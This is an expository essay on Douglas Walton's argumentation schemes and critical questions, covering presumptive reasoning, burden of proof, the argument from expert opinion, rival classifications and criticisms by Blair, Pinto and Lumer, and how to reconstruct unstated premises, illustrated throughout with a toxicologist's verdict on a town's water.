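# Walton's argumentation schemes and critical questions as a check on arguments

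## What presumptive arguments are and where the schemes came from

Argumentation schemes are templates for common types of argument, such as the appeal to an expert, the analogy and the appeal to consequences. Each has premises and a conclusion with blanks to fill in, and comes with a list of critical questions about how arguments of that type fail. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton (1942–2020), who taught at Winnipeg and later held a chair at Windsor, spent much of his career collecting and analysing schemes. He wrote or co-wrote more than 50 books (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, *In memoriam Douglas N. Walton*, 2020) and is probably best known for his work on schemes and on types of dialogue.

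Most arguments that fit Walton's schemes do not prove their conclusions. One example is "Dr Rao, a toxicologist, says the town's water is safe to drink, so it is safe to drink." This gives someone who can't test the water a decent reason to drink it. But Dr Rao could be mistaken or lying, in which case the premise would be true and the conclusion false. The argument is presumptive, which means that its premises justify accepting the conclusion for now, unless something counts against it. It is also defeasible, which means that new information can overturn it even if the premises stay true.

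### Proof, statistics and presumption

In *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments* (2001), Walton distinguished three kinds of argument by how strongly true premises count against a false conclusion. A deductively valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. In an inductively strong argument that combination is improbable, and one can often calculate how improbable. In the third kind that combination is only implausible.

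Walton borrows an example about marbles. If a bag holds only red marbles and you take one out, you can deduce that it is red. If you do not know the colours, take out a red marble and conclude that the whole bag is red, you are making an induction, though a weak one because your sample is a single marble. If you find a red marble on the floor near a bag of red marbles and conclude that it came from the bag, you are making an intelligent guess rather than a deduction or an induction. The guess holds until you learn, say, that somebody put the marble there to mislead you.

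Writers call this third category abductive, plausible, defeasible or presumptive, and Walton found no settled theory that distinguished the terms. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, fits the marble example well but fits appeals to experts less well. If a physician tells you that you have measles, you can say that the best explanation for the physician's statement is that you have measles, but Walton thought this fit was awkward and not very illuminating. "Presumptive" better describes the argument in the Dr Rao example.

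*The "Logic" of Informal Logic* (Blair, 2007) reports the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's view that presumptive arguments rely on how things go normally, or as a rule, and not on mere probabilities. In Walton's simplest case, John's hat is not on the peg, so the reasoner concludes that John has left the house. The reasoner has no count of past cases and relies on an unstated generalisation about what an empty peg normally means. The argument about Dr Rao likewise relies only on the ordinary expectation that toxicologists know about poisons. It would be a statistical argument if, for example, an auditor had followed up a thousand safety verdicts by toxicologists, found 970 of them correct, and concluded from that figure that Dr Rao is probably right.

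Not everyone treats presumptive arguments as a third category. LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise*, a textbook chapter, treats a legitimate appeal to authority as an argument that is often inductively strong, and stronger the better the authority. Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, admired Walton's project but objected to his calling presumptive reasoning inherently tentative. Blair gave the example of his own doctor, an expert on damaged knees, who examined his knee and prescribed ibuprofen in line with standard practice. Since there was no reason against taking it, the presumption that he should was extremely strong. Blair preferred to classify arguments by defeasibility, meaning whether new information can undo them while their premises stand. Only deductive arguments can't be undone this way. Blair admitted that this groups inductive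 and presumptive arguments together, and he offered no way to separate them.

Blair is surely right that an argument can be open to defeat without being weak. The boundary between presumptive and inductive arguments is unsettled, but a sceptical householder can ask Dr Rao the same questions whichever label is correct. The boundary matters more when deciding how far an answer should raise or lower confidence in the conclusion.

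### Proponent, respondent and burden of proof

Walton explains the force of a presumptive argument through a dialogue in which a proponent puts the argument forward and a respondent tests it. One person can play both roles, as when someone argues herself into a decision and then looks for flaws in her reasoning. The burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence on a point or lose that point, shifts between the two parties.

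A presumption falls between an assertion and an assumption. A proponent who asserts a claim must support it on request or retract it, while one who assumes it for the sake of discussion has no obligation to do either. A proponent who presumes a claim does not have to prove it, but must give it up if the respondent disproves it. For example, if someone has been missing for years and no evidence has turned up that they are alive, a court can presume they are dead so that the estate can go to the heirs. If the person returns, the presumption lapses.

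*Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) describes how critical questions work in this exchange. A respondent who accepts the premises of an argument that fits a scheme must provisionally accept its conclusion. If the respondent then asks one of the scheme's critical questions and the proponent has no adequate answer, the argument defaults. An adequate answer restores the argument's original weight.

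Presumptive arguments differ from statistical ones in how they can be challenged. Walton points out that just asking whether the sample was large enough does not weaken an inductively strong argument, because the critic has to show that it was too small. With a presumptive argument, asking the right question can be enough to suspend acceptance, although Walton came to think that some questions do this only when backed by evidence.

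A respondent who does bring evidence can use it to undercut an argument or to rebut it. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction with an example that Walton (2014) retells in *On a Razor's Edge*. An object looks red, so you take it to be red. Then you learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. The red light is an undercutter, which is a reason to think that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. A rebuttal, in Pollock's sense, is a separate argument for the opposite conclusion. Evidence that Dr Rao has never seen a sample or a test result from the town would undercut the argument about the water, while a laboratory report of dangerous lead levels would rebut it.

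### Why textbooks listed such arguments as fallacies

For a long time, logic textbooks covered arguments from expert opinion in the chapter on fallacies, under "appeal to authority", alongside arguments from ignorance, personal attacks and slippery slopes. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications*, trace the attitude behind this to the Enlightenment, when people came to believe that rational thinking takes only two forms, deductive logic and the inductive reasoning of games of chance. By that standard, Dr Rao's argument is either a failed proof or an inductive argument without data. Walton adds that in a more positivistic era many people regarded an expert's word as subjective testimony that should always yield to empirical facts.

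In 1970 the logician C. L. Hamblin complained that the standard textbook treatment of fallacies had changed little since Aristotle's list of thirteen, and he called it "incredibly tradition-bound" (quoted in Lander University's *Introduction to Logic*).

A blanket condemnation of appeals to experts is unworkable, because courts depend on ballistics and DNA experts and patients depend on doctors. Walton and colleagues instead judge case by case whether an appeal to an expert is strong, weak or fallacious. People tend to defer to experts, and a layperson who challenges one can look presumptuous, so a clever arguer can exploit their reluctance to object. On Walton's account, it is a fallacy to treat the expert's word as beyond question, but not to rely on it provisionally.

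### The scheme for argument from expert opinion

Walton published the scheme in several versions. The first, from 1989, had three premises, one of them stating that the claim falls within the expert's domain. Later versions fold that statement into the major premise. The conclusion varies too: in the 2008 compendium it is flatly "A is true (false)", while the versions of 1989 and 2001 have the more careful form, which makes the provisional character of the argument explicit. In the wording of 2001, with Dr Rao's case alongside, the scheme runs:

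| Part | Wording | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise | Source E is an expert in subject domain S containing proposition A. | Dr Rao is an expert in toxicology, and the safety of the town's water is a matter for toxicology. |
| Minor premise | E asserts that proposition A (in domain S) is true (false). | Dr Rao says that the town's water is safe to drink. |
| Conclusion | A may plausibly be taken to be true (false). | Unless something counts against it, accept that the water is safe to drink. |

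Six critical questions go with it:

| Question | Wording | Put to the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | How good a toxicologist is Dr Rao? |
| 2. Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Is the safety of this water a question for a toxicologist? |
| 3. Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | What exactly did Dr Rao say, and does "safe to drink" follow from it? |
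| 4. Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | Is Dr Rao honest? |
| 5. Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Do other experts who know the supply agree? |
| 6. Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | Did Dr Rao rely on tests of the water? |

Walton derived the six critical questions from examples of fallacious appeals to experts and from years of teaching students to handle such appeals. He did not think they were the only possible questions, and each can lead to more detailed sub-questions. The argument grows stronger as its proponent answers more of them well, even if it began weak.

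Mizrahi argued in 2013 that an expert's say-so gives a claim weak support or none, citing studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the barest form of the argument, "Expert E says that A, therefore A", and refuses to let other premises count. Mizrahi also assumes that the link from the expert's word to the truth must be either a strict rule or a statistical one, whereas Walton treats it as a generalisation that allows exceptions. Walton holds that it is better to accept an expert's word tentatively and stay ready to question it than to trust or dismiss experts wholesale.

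That answers the charge that every appeal to an expert is a fallacy, but not the objection based on experts' track records. The presumption depends on the expectation that experts are normally right. If the experts in some field are right hardly more often than a coin toss, that expectation does not hold in that field, and asking critical questions cannot restore it.

### From Aristotle's topics to the 2008 compendium

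Aristotle collected general principles from which a speaker could build arguments, and called them *topoi*, or "places". One of them is that if more of one thing means more of another, the first thing is the second. A speaker can use it to argue from "doing greater injustice is a greater evil" to "doing injustice is an evil". Cicero reduced Aristotle's list to twenty. Boethius, whose treatises passed the subject on to the Middle Ages, paired each argument with the maxim that supports it. For example, the argument that justice is advantageous because every virtue is advantageous rests on the maxim that what belongs to the genus belongs to the species. Macagno and colleagues concede that few of these *topoi* look much like Walton's schemes, though the one for analogy is recognisable.

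Two books revived the subject in 1958 after long neglect. In *The New Rhetoric*, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca described many types of everyday argument, mostly in prose and without set forms. Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* contributed the idea of a warrant, the general rule that is supposed to justify the step from an argument's premises to its conclusion.

Walton adopted the format that Hastings (1962) developed in *A Reformulation of the Modes of Reasoning in Argumentation*, a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University that later writers usually date to 1963. Hastings wrote out the premises and conclusion of each type of argument, expressed one premise as a Toulmin warrant and attached critical questions. The two questions for the argument from sign ("here are bear tracks, so a bear passed this way") were how strongly the sign correlates with the event and whether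 some other event would account for the sign more reliably. Hardly anyone followed this up for many years.

In 1978, Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Tjark Kruiger in Amsterdam made schemes and critical questions part of a procedure for testing arguments in discussion. Their approach grew into the school of pragma-dialectics, which treats argument as a way for two parties to resolve a difference of opinion. Van Eemeren and Garssen explain in *Argument schemes* (2019) that, in principle, the parties first agree which schemes they will admit and how to test them. An argument then has to justify accepting a standpoint but need not prove it true. The school uses only three broad schemes, for signs, comparisons and causes.

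Manfred Kienpointner's *Alltagslogik* (1992) gave a finely divided list that also included deductive and inductive forms. Walton's *Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning* (1996) covered only presumptive arguments, about twenty-six types, and followed Hastings in pairing schemes with questions. In the 2008 compendium, Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno gathered more than sixty schemes, nearly all from earlier literature.

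### The steps of a check

Atkinson and colleagues describe the use of schemes Walton stressed most. A person matches an argument to a scheme, checks that the scheme applies, and then, if the premises seem acceptable but the conclusion still does not, asks the critical questions. A full check, including the decisions those questions involve, goes as follows.

1. Find the scheme. "Dr Rao, a toxicologist, says" points to expert opinion.
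2. Write out what the speaker left unsaid. Dr Rao's argument is an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion, because nobody has said that the safety of this water is a matter for toxicology.
3. Put the critical questions that belong to the scheme.
4. Decide, for each question, who has to produce evidence: the person relying on Dr Rao, or the person raising the doubt.
5. Decide when the respondent has asked enough and must accept the conclusion or produce an argument against it.
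6. Weigh the answers, and settle how much confidence in the water they leave.

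## The catalogue of schemes and what justifies an entry

The 2008 compendium fills about forty pages of *Argumentation Schemes*. *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (Lumer, 2022) counts 104 schemes in it, made up of 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes. Others count 96, because people differ over which subtypes to count separately. The entries range from broad patterns, such as the argument from analogy, to narrow ones, such as the argument from waste. A doctoral student who despairs of her thesis uses the argument from waste when she carries on because stopping would throw away years of work.

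A scheme is less abstract than a logical form. The argument "If the pump is off, the tank is empty; the pump is off; so the tank is empty" becomes modus ponens when letters replace all its content: if p, then q; p; so q. In the scheme for expert opinion, letters replace only the expert, the field and the claim. The words "expert" and "asserts" remain, and without them a critic would have no reason to ask about credentials or honesty. Lumer therefore places schemes between particular arguments and logical forms.

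By Lumer's count, 23 of the 104 schemes are deductively valid, and five more become valid once you add premises that are true by definition. The other 76 are presumptive. Forty-nine schemes have no critical questions, while others have as many as seven.

### Six schemes written out

The table paraphrases six of the commonest presumptive schemes. The examples are about the same town's water as Dr Rao's verdict.

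| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion | Critical questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position to know | Source a is in a position to know about a subject that includes claim A. a asserts A. | A is true. | Is a in a position to know whether A is true? Is a honest and reliable? Did a assert A? | The night operator says that the filter failed on Tuesday, so it failed on Tuesday. |
| Example | In this case, something with property F also has property G. | Generally, things with F have G. | Is the premise true? Does the example support the generalisation? Is it typical? How strong is the generalisation? Do special circumstances make the example a poor guide? | Hilltown switched to river water and its pipes corroded, so towns that switch to river water get corroded pipes. |
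| Analogy | Case 1 is generally similar to case 2. A is true in case 1. | A is true in case 2. | Do differences between the cases weaken the comparison? Is A true in case 1? Is there another case similar to case 1 in which A is false? | Chlorine made the next valley's water safe, and our supply is much like theirs, so chlorine will make ours safe. |
| Correlation to cause | There is a positive correlation between A and B. | A causes B. | Is there really a correlation? Is there reason to think it more than a coincidence? Could a third factor cause both? | Stomach complaints rise in months when the river is high, so high water causes them. |
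| Sign | A is true in this situation. B is generally true when its sign, A, is true. | B is true in this situation. | How strongly does the sign correlate with the event? Would other events account for the sign more reliably? | The tap water is brown, so the pipes are rusting. |
| Negative consequences | Bringing about A might have bad consequences. | One should not bring about A. | How likely are the consequences? What evidence is there that they would follow? Are there good consequences to set against them? | Closing the well might ruin the farms, so the council should not close it. |

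Some entries are special cases of others. Walton and Macagno (2015), in *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, treat the argument from expert opinion as a kind of argument from position to know in which the source must also be an expert. Their example is a visitor who asks a passer-by the way to City Hall and hears that it is two blocks east. They say that the passer-by has a working knowledge of the city's streets but is not an expert in the sense that a court would recognise. Students often call her an expert, and a critic who did the same would ask about qualifications she doesn't need.

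The critical questions for argument from expert opinion include one about whether other experts agree, but those for argument from position to know include none about other sources. Lumer finds this astonishing, since two passers-by can contradict each other just as two experts can.

The argument from negative consequences has a positive counterpart, which recommends an action for its good results. Reasoning from a goal to a means of achieving it is a separate entry, and Walton and colleagues attach five critical questions to it.

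The entry for correlation to cause may surprise readers who have learned that correlation is not causation. Walton and Macagno describe it as a heuristic, a short cut from a correlation to a causal explanation of it. In the example, heavy rain could both raise the river and wash sewage into the supply, and the third question is meant to catch such cases. But if an argument is so easy to fault, it is fair to ask why it supports its conclusion at all.

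### How much the catalogue covers

Walton collected everyday arguments, grouped those of the same type, judged how strong they were and abstracted a standard form from each group. He and his co-authors presented the resulting schemes as the most common forms of presumptive reasoning in everyday life, law and science, not as a complete list.

Walton and Macagno describe two counts that give some idea of the catalogue's coverage. For one of them, Feng and Hirst (2011) used Araucaria, a database of about 660 hand-annotated arguments from newspapers, court cases and similar sources. Among the arguments annotated with Walton's schemes, five schemes accounted for 61 per cent of the occurrences: example, cause to effect, practical reasoning, consequences and verbal classification. This suggests that a beginner could analyse many arguments with a short list of schemes, but it doesn't show how many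 arguments fit no scheme.

Hansen and Walton (2013) looked for arguments that fitted no scheme. Six people sorted arguments that candidates had used in an Ontario provincial election, using a list of 14 schemes and the option "none of the above". More than a third fitted none of the 14. Hansen and Walton then added existing schemes to the list, such as practical reasoning, and proposed two new ones, one for arguments that an opponent's policy is unfair and one for arguments that an opponent has priorities in the wrong order.

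Lumer's estimate is much harsher, as he doubts that the compendium contains even one per cent of the schemes that one could write in the same style. Deductive logic alone has more than a hundred current forms of inference, and each could yield many schemes when filled with typical content. The compendium also leaves out the long, many-layered arguments of historians and scientists. Yet he finds some of its entries superfluous, such as the argument from what everybody in a well-placed group accepts, which is only a special case of the argument from position to know.

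These figures do not conflict, because Lumer counts possible schemes and the other researchers counted arguments people had made. Omitting a scheme that nobody uses leaves a gap in the theory, but it matters little to someone checking a newspaper column. The Ontario result is more worrying for practical users, although it concerns a list of 14 and not the full compendium.

### Ways of sorting the schemes

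A list of 104 entries is too long to search from memory, so several theorists have tried to group them. Walton and Macagno sort 44 of the best-known presumptive schemes, first by whether an argument gets its strength from its source. Arguments from position to know and from expert opinion do, and personal attacks work by discrediting a source. Walton and Macagno divide the remaining arguments into practical ones, which recommend or reject an action and include the argument from negative consequences, and ones about what is the case. Arguments of the second kind are used either to apply rules to cases, as they think arguments from analogy are, or to discover a new rule or fact, as arguments from sign and from correlation are.

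The 2008 version had only three groups: reasoning, source-based arguments, and arguments that apply rules to cases. Walton and Macagno replaced "reasoning" with discovery arguments and practical reasoning because its schemes had nothing in common except that they did not fit the other two groups.

They also considered sorting schemes by strength into deductive, inductive and presumptive, and found that one scheme could belong to all three groups. The argument from expert opinion is deductively valid if you assume that the expert knows everything in the field. It is inductive if you can quantify the expert's track record. In most everyday and legal cases you can do neither, so the argument is presumptive.

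The pragma-dialectical school manages with three types, and van Eemeren and Garssen attach one basic question to each.

- In symptomatic argumentation, one thing is a sign or mark of another. The critic asks whether it really is.
- In comparison argumentation, one thing resembles another. Camera surveillance will work in the Amsterdam metro, someone argues, because it works in the London Underground. The critic asks whether the two are comparable.
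- In causal argumentation, one thing leads to another. Alfonso must be tired because he has exercised for a long time. The critic asks whether long exercise does lead to tiredness.

The subtypes add further questions. For example, the school treats the argument from consequences, which it calls pragmatic argumentation, as a subtype of causal argumentation. The three types are easier to remember than Walton's list, but their basic questions are less specific. Someone who asks whether an expert's word is a sign of the truth still has to think to ask about the expert's field, honesty and evidence.

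Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, describe a third approach, which Katzav and Reed developed in 2004. It sorts arguments by warrant, using the relation that carries an argument from its premises to its conclusion, which Katzav and Reed call a relation of conveyance. "The main burst, so the cellar is flooded" relies on the relation between a particular cause and its effect. Other arguments rely on the relation between a genus and its species, on sameness of meaning, or on the conservation of some quantity.

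In 2016, Jean Wagemans proposed a Periodic Table of Arguments, which sorts arguments by the make-up of their statements. He first asks whether the premise and conclusion share a subject, as in "The water is unsafe because it is brown", or a predicate, as in "Our water is treatable because theirs is". Next, he separates arguments about the matter itself from those about a statement, such as "It is true that the water is safe, because Dr Rao says so." Finally, he notes whether the premise and conclusion are statements of fact, value or policy. Unlike Walton's list, the table has a place for combinations that nobody has yet named.

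These systems divide the same arguments differently. Blair, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, noticed that the examples of argument from sign are mixed. Only a bear's paw makes a bear track, but people bite their nails for reasons other than worry. The link between worry and nail-biting is psychological, while the one between a falling barometer and a storm is physical. Someone sorting by warrant might well separate these arguments. A critic can keep them together because it makes sense to ask in each case whether something else accounts for the sign, even though another explanation is far more likely for bitten nails than for paw prints.

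Blair also pointed out that one argument can fit templates of different generality. If June tells him to take ibuprofen because his doctor prescribed it, her argument fits a template about doctors and treatments, but it fits a broader one about authorities and solutions to problems equally well. Walton's 1996 book gave no rule for choosing between them.

Blair held that people classify things for a purpose, so there can be many compatible classifications and no single correct one. Godden and Walton agree. Shecaira (2016), in *How to Disagree About Argument Schemes*, adds that theorists who defend rival schemes for the same type of argument often don't disagree, because their schemes serve different and compatible goals. Walton and Macagno designed their system mainly to help students fit an argument to a scheme, and secondarily to help programmers build tools that search texts for arguments.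 Such tools may need finer distinctions than students do.

This settles most of the dispute over sorting, but not which schemes should be in the catalogue, because a pattern can have a convenient place in a classification and still be a bad way to argue.

### Why fitting a scheme should support a conclusion

People write templates for bad arguments too. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) gives the example of the straw man, in Johnson and Blair's 1983 version. M attributes view Q to N, who actually holds a different view R, and criticises Q as though N held it. A criticism can fit this template exactly and be worthless. Walton held that a genuine scheme binds anyone who accepts the premises, so he needed to explain what makes a scheme genuine. Blair demanded such an explanation in 1998, writing that the fact that people argue in a certain pattern does not show that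 their premises warrant their conclusions.

Blair gave his own answer in 2001, which Godden and Walton quote at length. He starts with deduction. Someone contradicts herself if she accepts that all the town's wells are contaminated and that the school's well is one of them, but denies that the school's well is contaminated. She doesn't contradict herself if she accepts the premises about Dr Rao but denies that the water is safe, because toxicologists make mistakes. But suppose she also grants that an expert's word normally supports such a conclusion, and can point to nothing unusual about Dr Rao. If she still denies that the conclusion is even plausible, she must believe in some exception for which she has no evidence. She is then treating the less plausible as the more plausible, which Blair calls pragmatically inconsistent.

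Blair's answer explains why a householder who grants the inference can't just dismiss it, but it doesn't help with one who refuses to grant it. Suppose an astrologer declares the water safe. A householder can accept that the astrologer said so, know of nothing odd about this astrologer, and still consistently reject the conclusion, because she never agreed that an astrologer's word is evidence about water. Blair has shown that a good pattern of presumptive argument binds those who accept it, but he hasn't shown which patterns are good.

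Pinto, writing in the same year, doubted that schemes create presumptions. As Godden and Walton set out his objection, an argument that fits a scheme can fail in two ways. It may create a presumption and then lose it to new information, either an undercutter or a rebuttal. Or it may never create one, however well it fits the scheme, because a premise is unacceptable or the generalisation behind the argument does not hold. Pinto concluded that schemes are not standards of good argument. He held that an argument gets its force from the practical reasons for relying on that kind of evidence for that kind of question in that setting. He still valued schemes for their critical questions, but insisted that "it's we who do the evaluative work".

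Godden and Walton reply that the same reasoning would disqualify deductive logic. "All fish live in trees; salmon are fish; so salmon live in trees" has a valid form but gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion. Circular arguments can be valid too. Logicians still treat validity as a standard despite such cases, but they conclude that an argument needs more than validity.

Godden and Walton hold that a valid form picks out arguments with no counterexample, while a scheme picks out arguments that have no known counterexample, given the information at hand, and whose warrants establish a presumption in normal circumstances. They concede to Pinto that anyone who applies such a standard on a particular occasion has to justify doing so, and that the scheme alone can't settle whether an argument is good. They compare schemes to informal fallacies, saying that some arguments that fit a scheme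 are poor, just as some personal attacks are legitimate.

The reply works against Pinto's inference, since the failure of some instances does not show that a scheme sets no standard. But the comparison with deduction only partly succeeds. A logician can prove that modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the premises are about. So when a modus ponens argument fails to give a reason for its conclusion, the fault lies in its premises or in circularity, not in the step from premises to conclusion. Nobody has a proof like that for the argument from correlation to cause. Whether a correlation normally indicates a cause depends on what the world is like, and may differ between, say, a controlled trial and a trawl through town records.

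### Collecting arguments and justifying them

Lumer extends this complaint to the whole catalogue. Walton's method can show that people often use a pattern and that it seems reasonable to an experienced analyst, but it can't explain why one pattern is good and a similar one is not. Lumer compares students of the compendium to people who learn a foreign language by memorising sentences with gaps for names, without ever learning the grammar.

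Lumer also examines how Walton and his co-authors explain the force of schemes. They say that an argument that fits a scheme shifts the burden of proof because it is cogent, and that it is cogent because a rational person would accept its conclusion. To explain how an argument conveys its conclusion to the respondent, they appeal to the burden of proof again. Lumer objects that they never say why accepting the conclusion would be rational.

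His own test is whether an argument's premises guarantee that its conclusion is true, probably true or close to the truth. Of the 104 schemes, 79 fail. Four of these are deductively valid but contain a false premise. He thinks he could repair another 18, including position to know and expert opinion, with fairly simple additions. He sees no easy repair for the remaining 57, which include most of the schemes for analogy and practical argument.

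The repair of position to know shows what Lumer wants. He adds three premises to the two in the scheme:

1. The source is honest and reliable.
2. When an honest person makes a claim within his or her competence, the claim is true about 95 per cent of the time.
3. The listener has no better information on the matter.

The conclusion changes from "A is true" to "A has a probability of 0.95". Probability theory now accounts for the step, and the question about honesty has become a premise.

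Walton had already rejected treatments of this kind. Suppose two people are in a position to know, and one says the filter failed while the other says it didn't. If each statement gets a probability of 0.95, the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1.9, when they must add up to 1. Lumer answers that the third premise blocks this, because once the second person has spoken, the listener has better information and must start again from both statements. He adds that Walton's scheme faces the same problem, because it lets a listener conclude both that the filter failed and that it didn't.

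Lumer has the stronger argument in that exchange, but his revised scheme is harder to apply. The figure of 95 per cent is only an illustration, and a visitor who asks the way to City Hall has no statistics on the honesty and accuracy of passers-by. Walton intended presumptive arguments for just such situations. The visitor can still reason well by relying on a rough generalisation that people who know a town usually give correct directions. Lumer's version does state that generalisation, which the original scheme leaves unstated, so that someone can challenge it.

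Walton and Giovanni Sartor tried to justify the schemes in 2013. They argued that schemes are good tools for people with limited time and knowledge because they lead them to true beliefs and correct choices. If that is the justification, whether a scheme belongs in the catalogue depends on how well it performs. Correlation to cause, for instance, would belong only where most of the correlations that people notice have a causal explanation.

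In *A Simple Theory of Argument Schemes*, Goddu (2021) takes a more radical position, arguing that schemes are not useful as a fundamental part of a complete theory of arguments. On his account, a scheme is just a set of complete statements and statements with blanks, such as "x is an expert in y". This definition does not specify which sets are common or reasonable. People often expect schemes to help them find unstated premises and to provide a manageable list of argument types. Goddu accepts that his theory gives up both benefits, but he thinks those expectations are mistaken and recommends studying the statements with blanks instead.

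Lumer wants to keep the schemes as a practical tool. He grants that beginners may find them easier than an abstract theory, and that well-chosen critical questions direct attention to typical weaknesses. Someone who wants to test what Dr Rao said can use the catalogue this way without deciding what a theory of argument should contain, but she can't treat an argument's fit with a listed scheme as evidence that its conclusion is true.

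## Matching an argument to a scheme and finding its missing premises

A check starts with interpretation, because a critic can't choose the right questions until she knows the type of argument, and most speakers leave part of their argument out. The critic finds the conclusion, notes words that hint at the type of argument, and compares the text with a few candidate schemes. She then fills in the blanks of the scheme that fits best and marks any she can't fill from the text.

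### Filling in the blanks

In "Dr Rao, a toxicologist, says the town's water is safe to drink, so it is safe to drink", the word "so" introduces the conclusion. "Therefore" and "which means that" also introduce conclusions, while "because" and "since" usually introduce premises. These words are only clues; "since", for example, can also refer to time. Many arguments contain no such words, so the critic has to work out which statement the others are meant to support.

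The conclusion is easy to get slightly wrong. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, print a forum post next to a summary of its argument. The writer of the post opens by saying that public schooling "is not as bad as some may think". The summary begins "I claim that public schools are good", a stronger claim. A critic could refute that claim without refuting anything the writer said.

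The critic next looks for words that indicate the type of argument. "A toxicologist" and "says" suggest an argument from expert opinion, because the first gives a qualification and the second reports an assertion. "Just as" would suggest an analogy, and "will lead to" an argument from consequences. The argument about Dr Rao also fits the scheme for position to know, of which expert opinion is a special case. The critic picks the narrower scheme because the speaker mentioned Dr Rao's profession. If the speaker had said "Dr Rao, who runs the treatment works", position to know would be the better match, and Dr Rao's qualifications would matter less.

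The most useful version of the expert opinion scheme for finding missing premises comes from *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002), a conference paper about Araucaria, the program behind the database that Feng and Hirst used. Users of Araucaria highlight the statements in a text, connect them in a diagram and pick a scheme from a list. The paper adds to the expert opinion scheme a conditional premise that links what the expert says to what is true. The table below applies this version to the Dr Rao example, with the major premise split in two because the speaker stated only half of it.

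| Part of the scheme | Filled in | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise: expertise | Dr Rao is an expert in toxicology. | Yes, in "a toxicologist" |
| Major premise: field | The safety of the town's drinking water is a matter for toxicology. | No |
| Minor premise | Dr Rao says that the water is safe to drink. | Yes |
| Conditional premise | If Dr Rao is an expert in a field that covers the safety of the water, and says that it is safe, then it may plausibly be taken to be safe. | No |
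| Conclusion | The water may plausibly be taken to be safe. | Yes, but without "may plausibly" |

Writing down the premise about the field makes its weakness easier to see. Toxicologists study poisons, but water can also make people ill because it contains bacteria, which microbiologists study. A speaker who had to state this premise might have concluded only that the water is free of dangerous chemicals.

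The conditional premise gives the argument the form of modus ponens, but the argument is not deductively valid because the conditional allows exceptions. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* calls this form defeasible modus ponens.

The same paper reports a doubt about whether "enthymeme" originally meant an incomplete argument. In the manuscripts of the *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle calls an enthymeme an incomplete syllogism, but the classicist Myles Burnyeat argued in 1994 that an early commentator probably inserted the word "incomplete", and that Aristotle meant an argument from a rule that holds for the most part. On that reading, the argument about Dr Rao would still be an enthymeme with every premise written out. Logicians have long used the word for incomplete arguments, so the older sense, if Burnyeat is right about it, now mostly interests historians.

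A critic could go on adding premises. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* considers a version that includes all six critical questions in the conditional, so that it applies only if the expert is also credible, personally reliable, in agreement with other experts and so on. Another version lists each of these conditions as a separate premise. Both versions technically work, but the long conditional is cumbersome and hard to remember. The paper recommends the version in the table, with the questions alongside it as a reminder for people who tend to defer to experts and can't think what to ask.

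Stopping early also keeps the critic from inventing part of the argument. Someone who relies on Dr Rao presumably thinks that toxicology covers drinking water, but she may never have wondered whether other toxicologists agree with Dr Rao, so their agreement may not be one of her premises.

### The rule that the schemes leave out

In the 2008 compendium, the scheme for expert opinion has no conditional premise. It goes straight from "E is an expert" and "E asserts A" to "A is true". A critic who fills in every blank in it still has an incomplete argument, because no premise links the expert's assertion to its truth. Lumer objects that most of Walton's schemes leave out a premise in this way, even though it would be easy to add the one that would make the arguments conclusive.

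This is a serious fault for someone looking for unstated premises. The general rule is often the weakest part of an argument, and a critic who works from the compendium may never write it down. The 2002 version does state the rule, but the phrase "may plausibly be taken to be true" is too vague to meet Lumer's test for a good argument. Still, a critic who can see the rule can dispute it, which is enough for this stage of the check.

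Adding a conditional from the premises to the conclusion makes any argument deductively valid. For example, "An astrologer says the water is safe, so it is safe" becomes valid with the added premise "If an astrologer says the water is safe, it is safe." Govier and Hitchcock therefore objected to supplying whatever would make an argument valid, because validity then can't distinguish a faithful reconstruction from an empty one. The practice can also misrepresent the speaker, who may have made a bad argument.

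A scheme helps here because its conditional is general. It covers all experts and all claims within their fields, so a critic can test it on other cases, such as economists' forecasts or doctors' diagnoses, and see how often it fails. The conditional about the astrologer covers only the step in dispute. Defending it would require a general rule about astrologers and their subject, and the defender would then have to say what that subject is.

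### What the speaker meant and what the argument needs

Godden and Walton distinguish unstated premises that the speaker accepts from those that the argument merely needs in order to succeed. They say that matching an argument to a scheme shows the critic what its success depends on, even if the speaker can't fairly be credited with the missing premise.

Suppose the critic asks the speaker whether drinking water is a matter for toxicology. If she answers "Of course", she has accepted the premise. But she may answer "I've no idea, but Dr Rao drinks it every day." That suggests she was relying on Dr Rao's behaviour as a sign, rather than on Dr Rao's expertise. Godden and Walton say that if there is evidence an arguer would reject a premise, this is a reason to suspect that she had a different type of argument in mind.

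An argument's fit with a scheme isn't conclusive evidence that the arguer believes the scheme's missing premise, because people also misuse schemes. She may want the authority of a toxicologist without having to defend the claim that toxicology is the relevant field. If so, the critic should tell her that her argument depends on that premise, without claiming that she believes it.

A critic who gets this wrong commits the straw man fallacy, attacking a distorted version of what someone said. Some speakers exploit that risk by hinting at a claim so that they can deny it later, then accusing anyone who spells it out of misrepresenting them. A critic who presents the premise as something the argument needs is harder to dismiss, because she makes no claim about what the speaker privately thinks.

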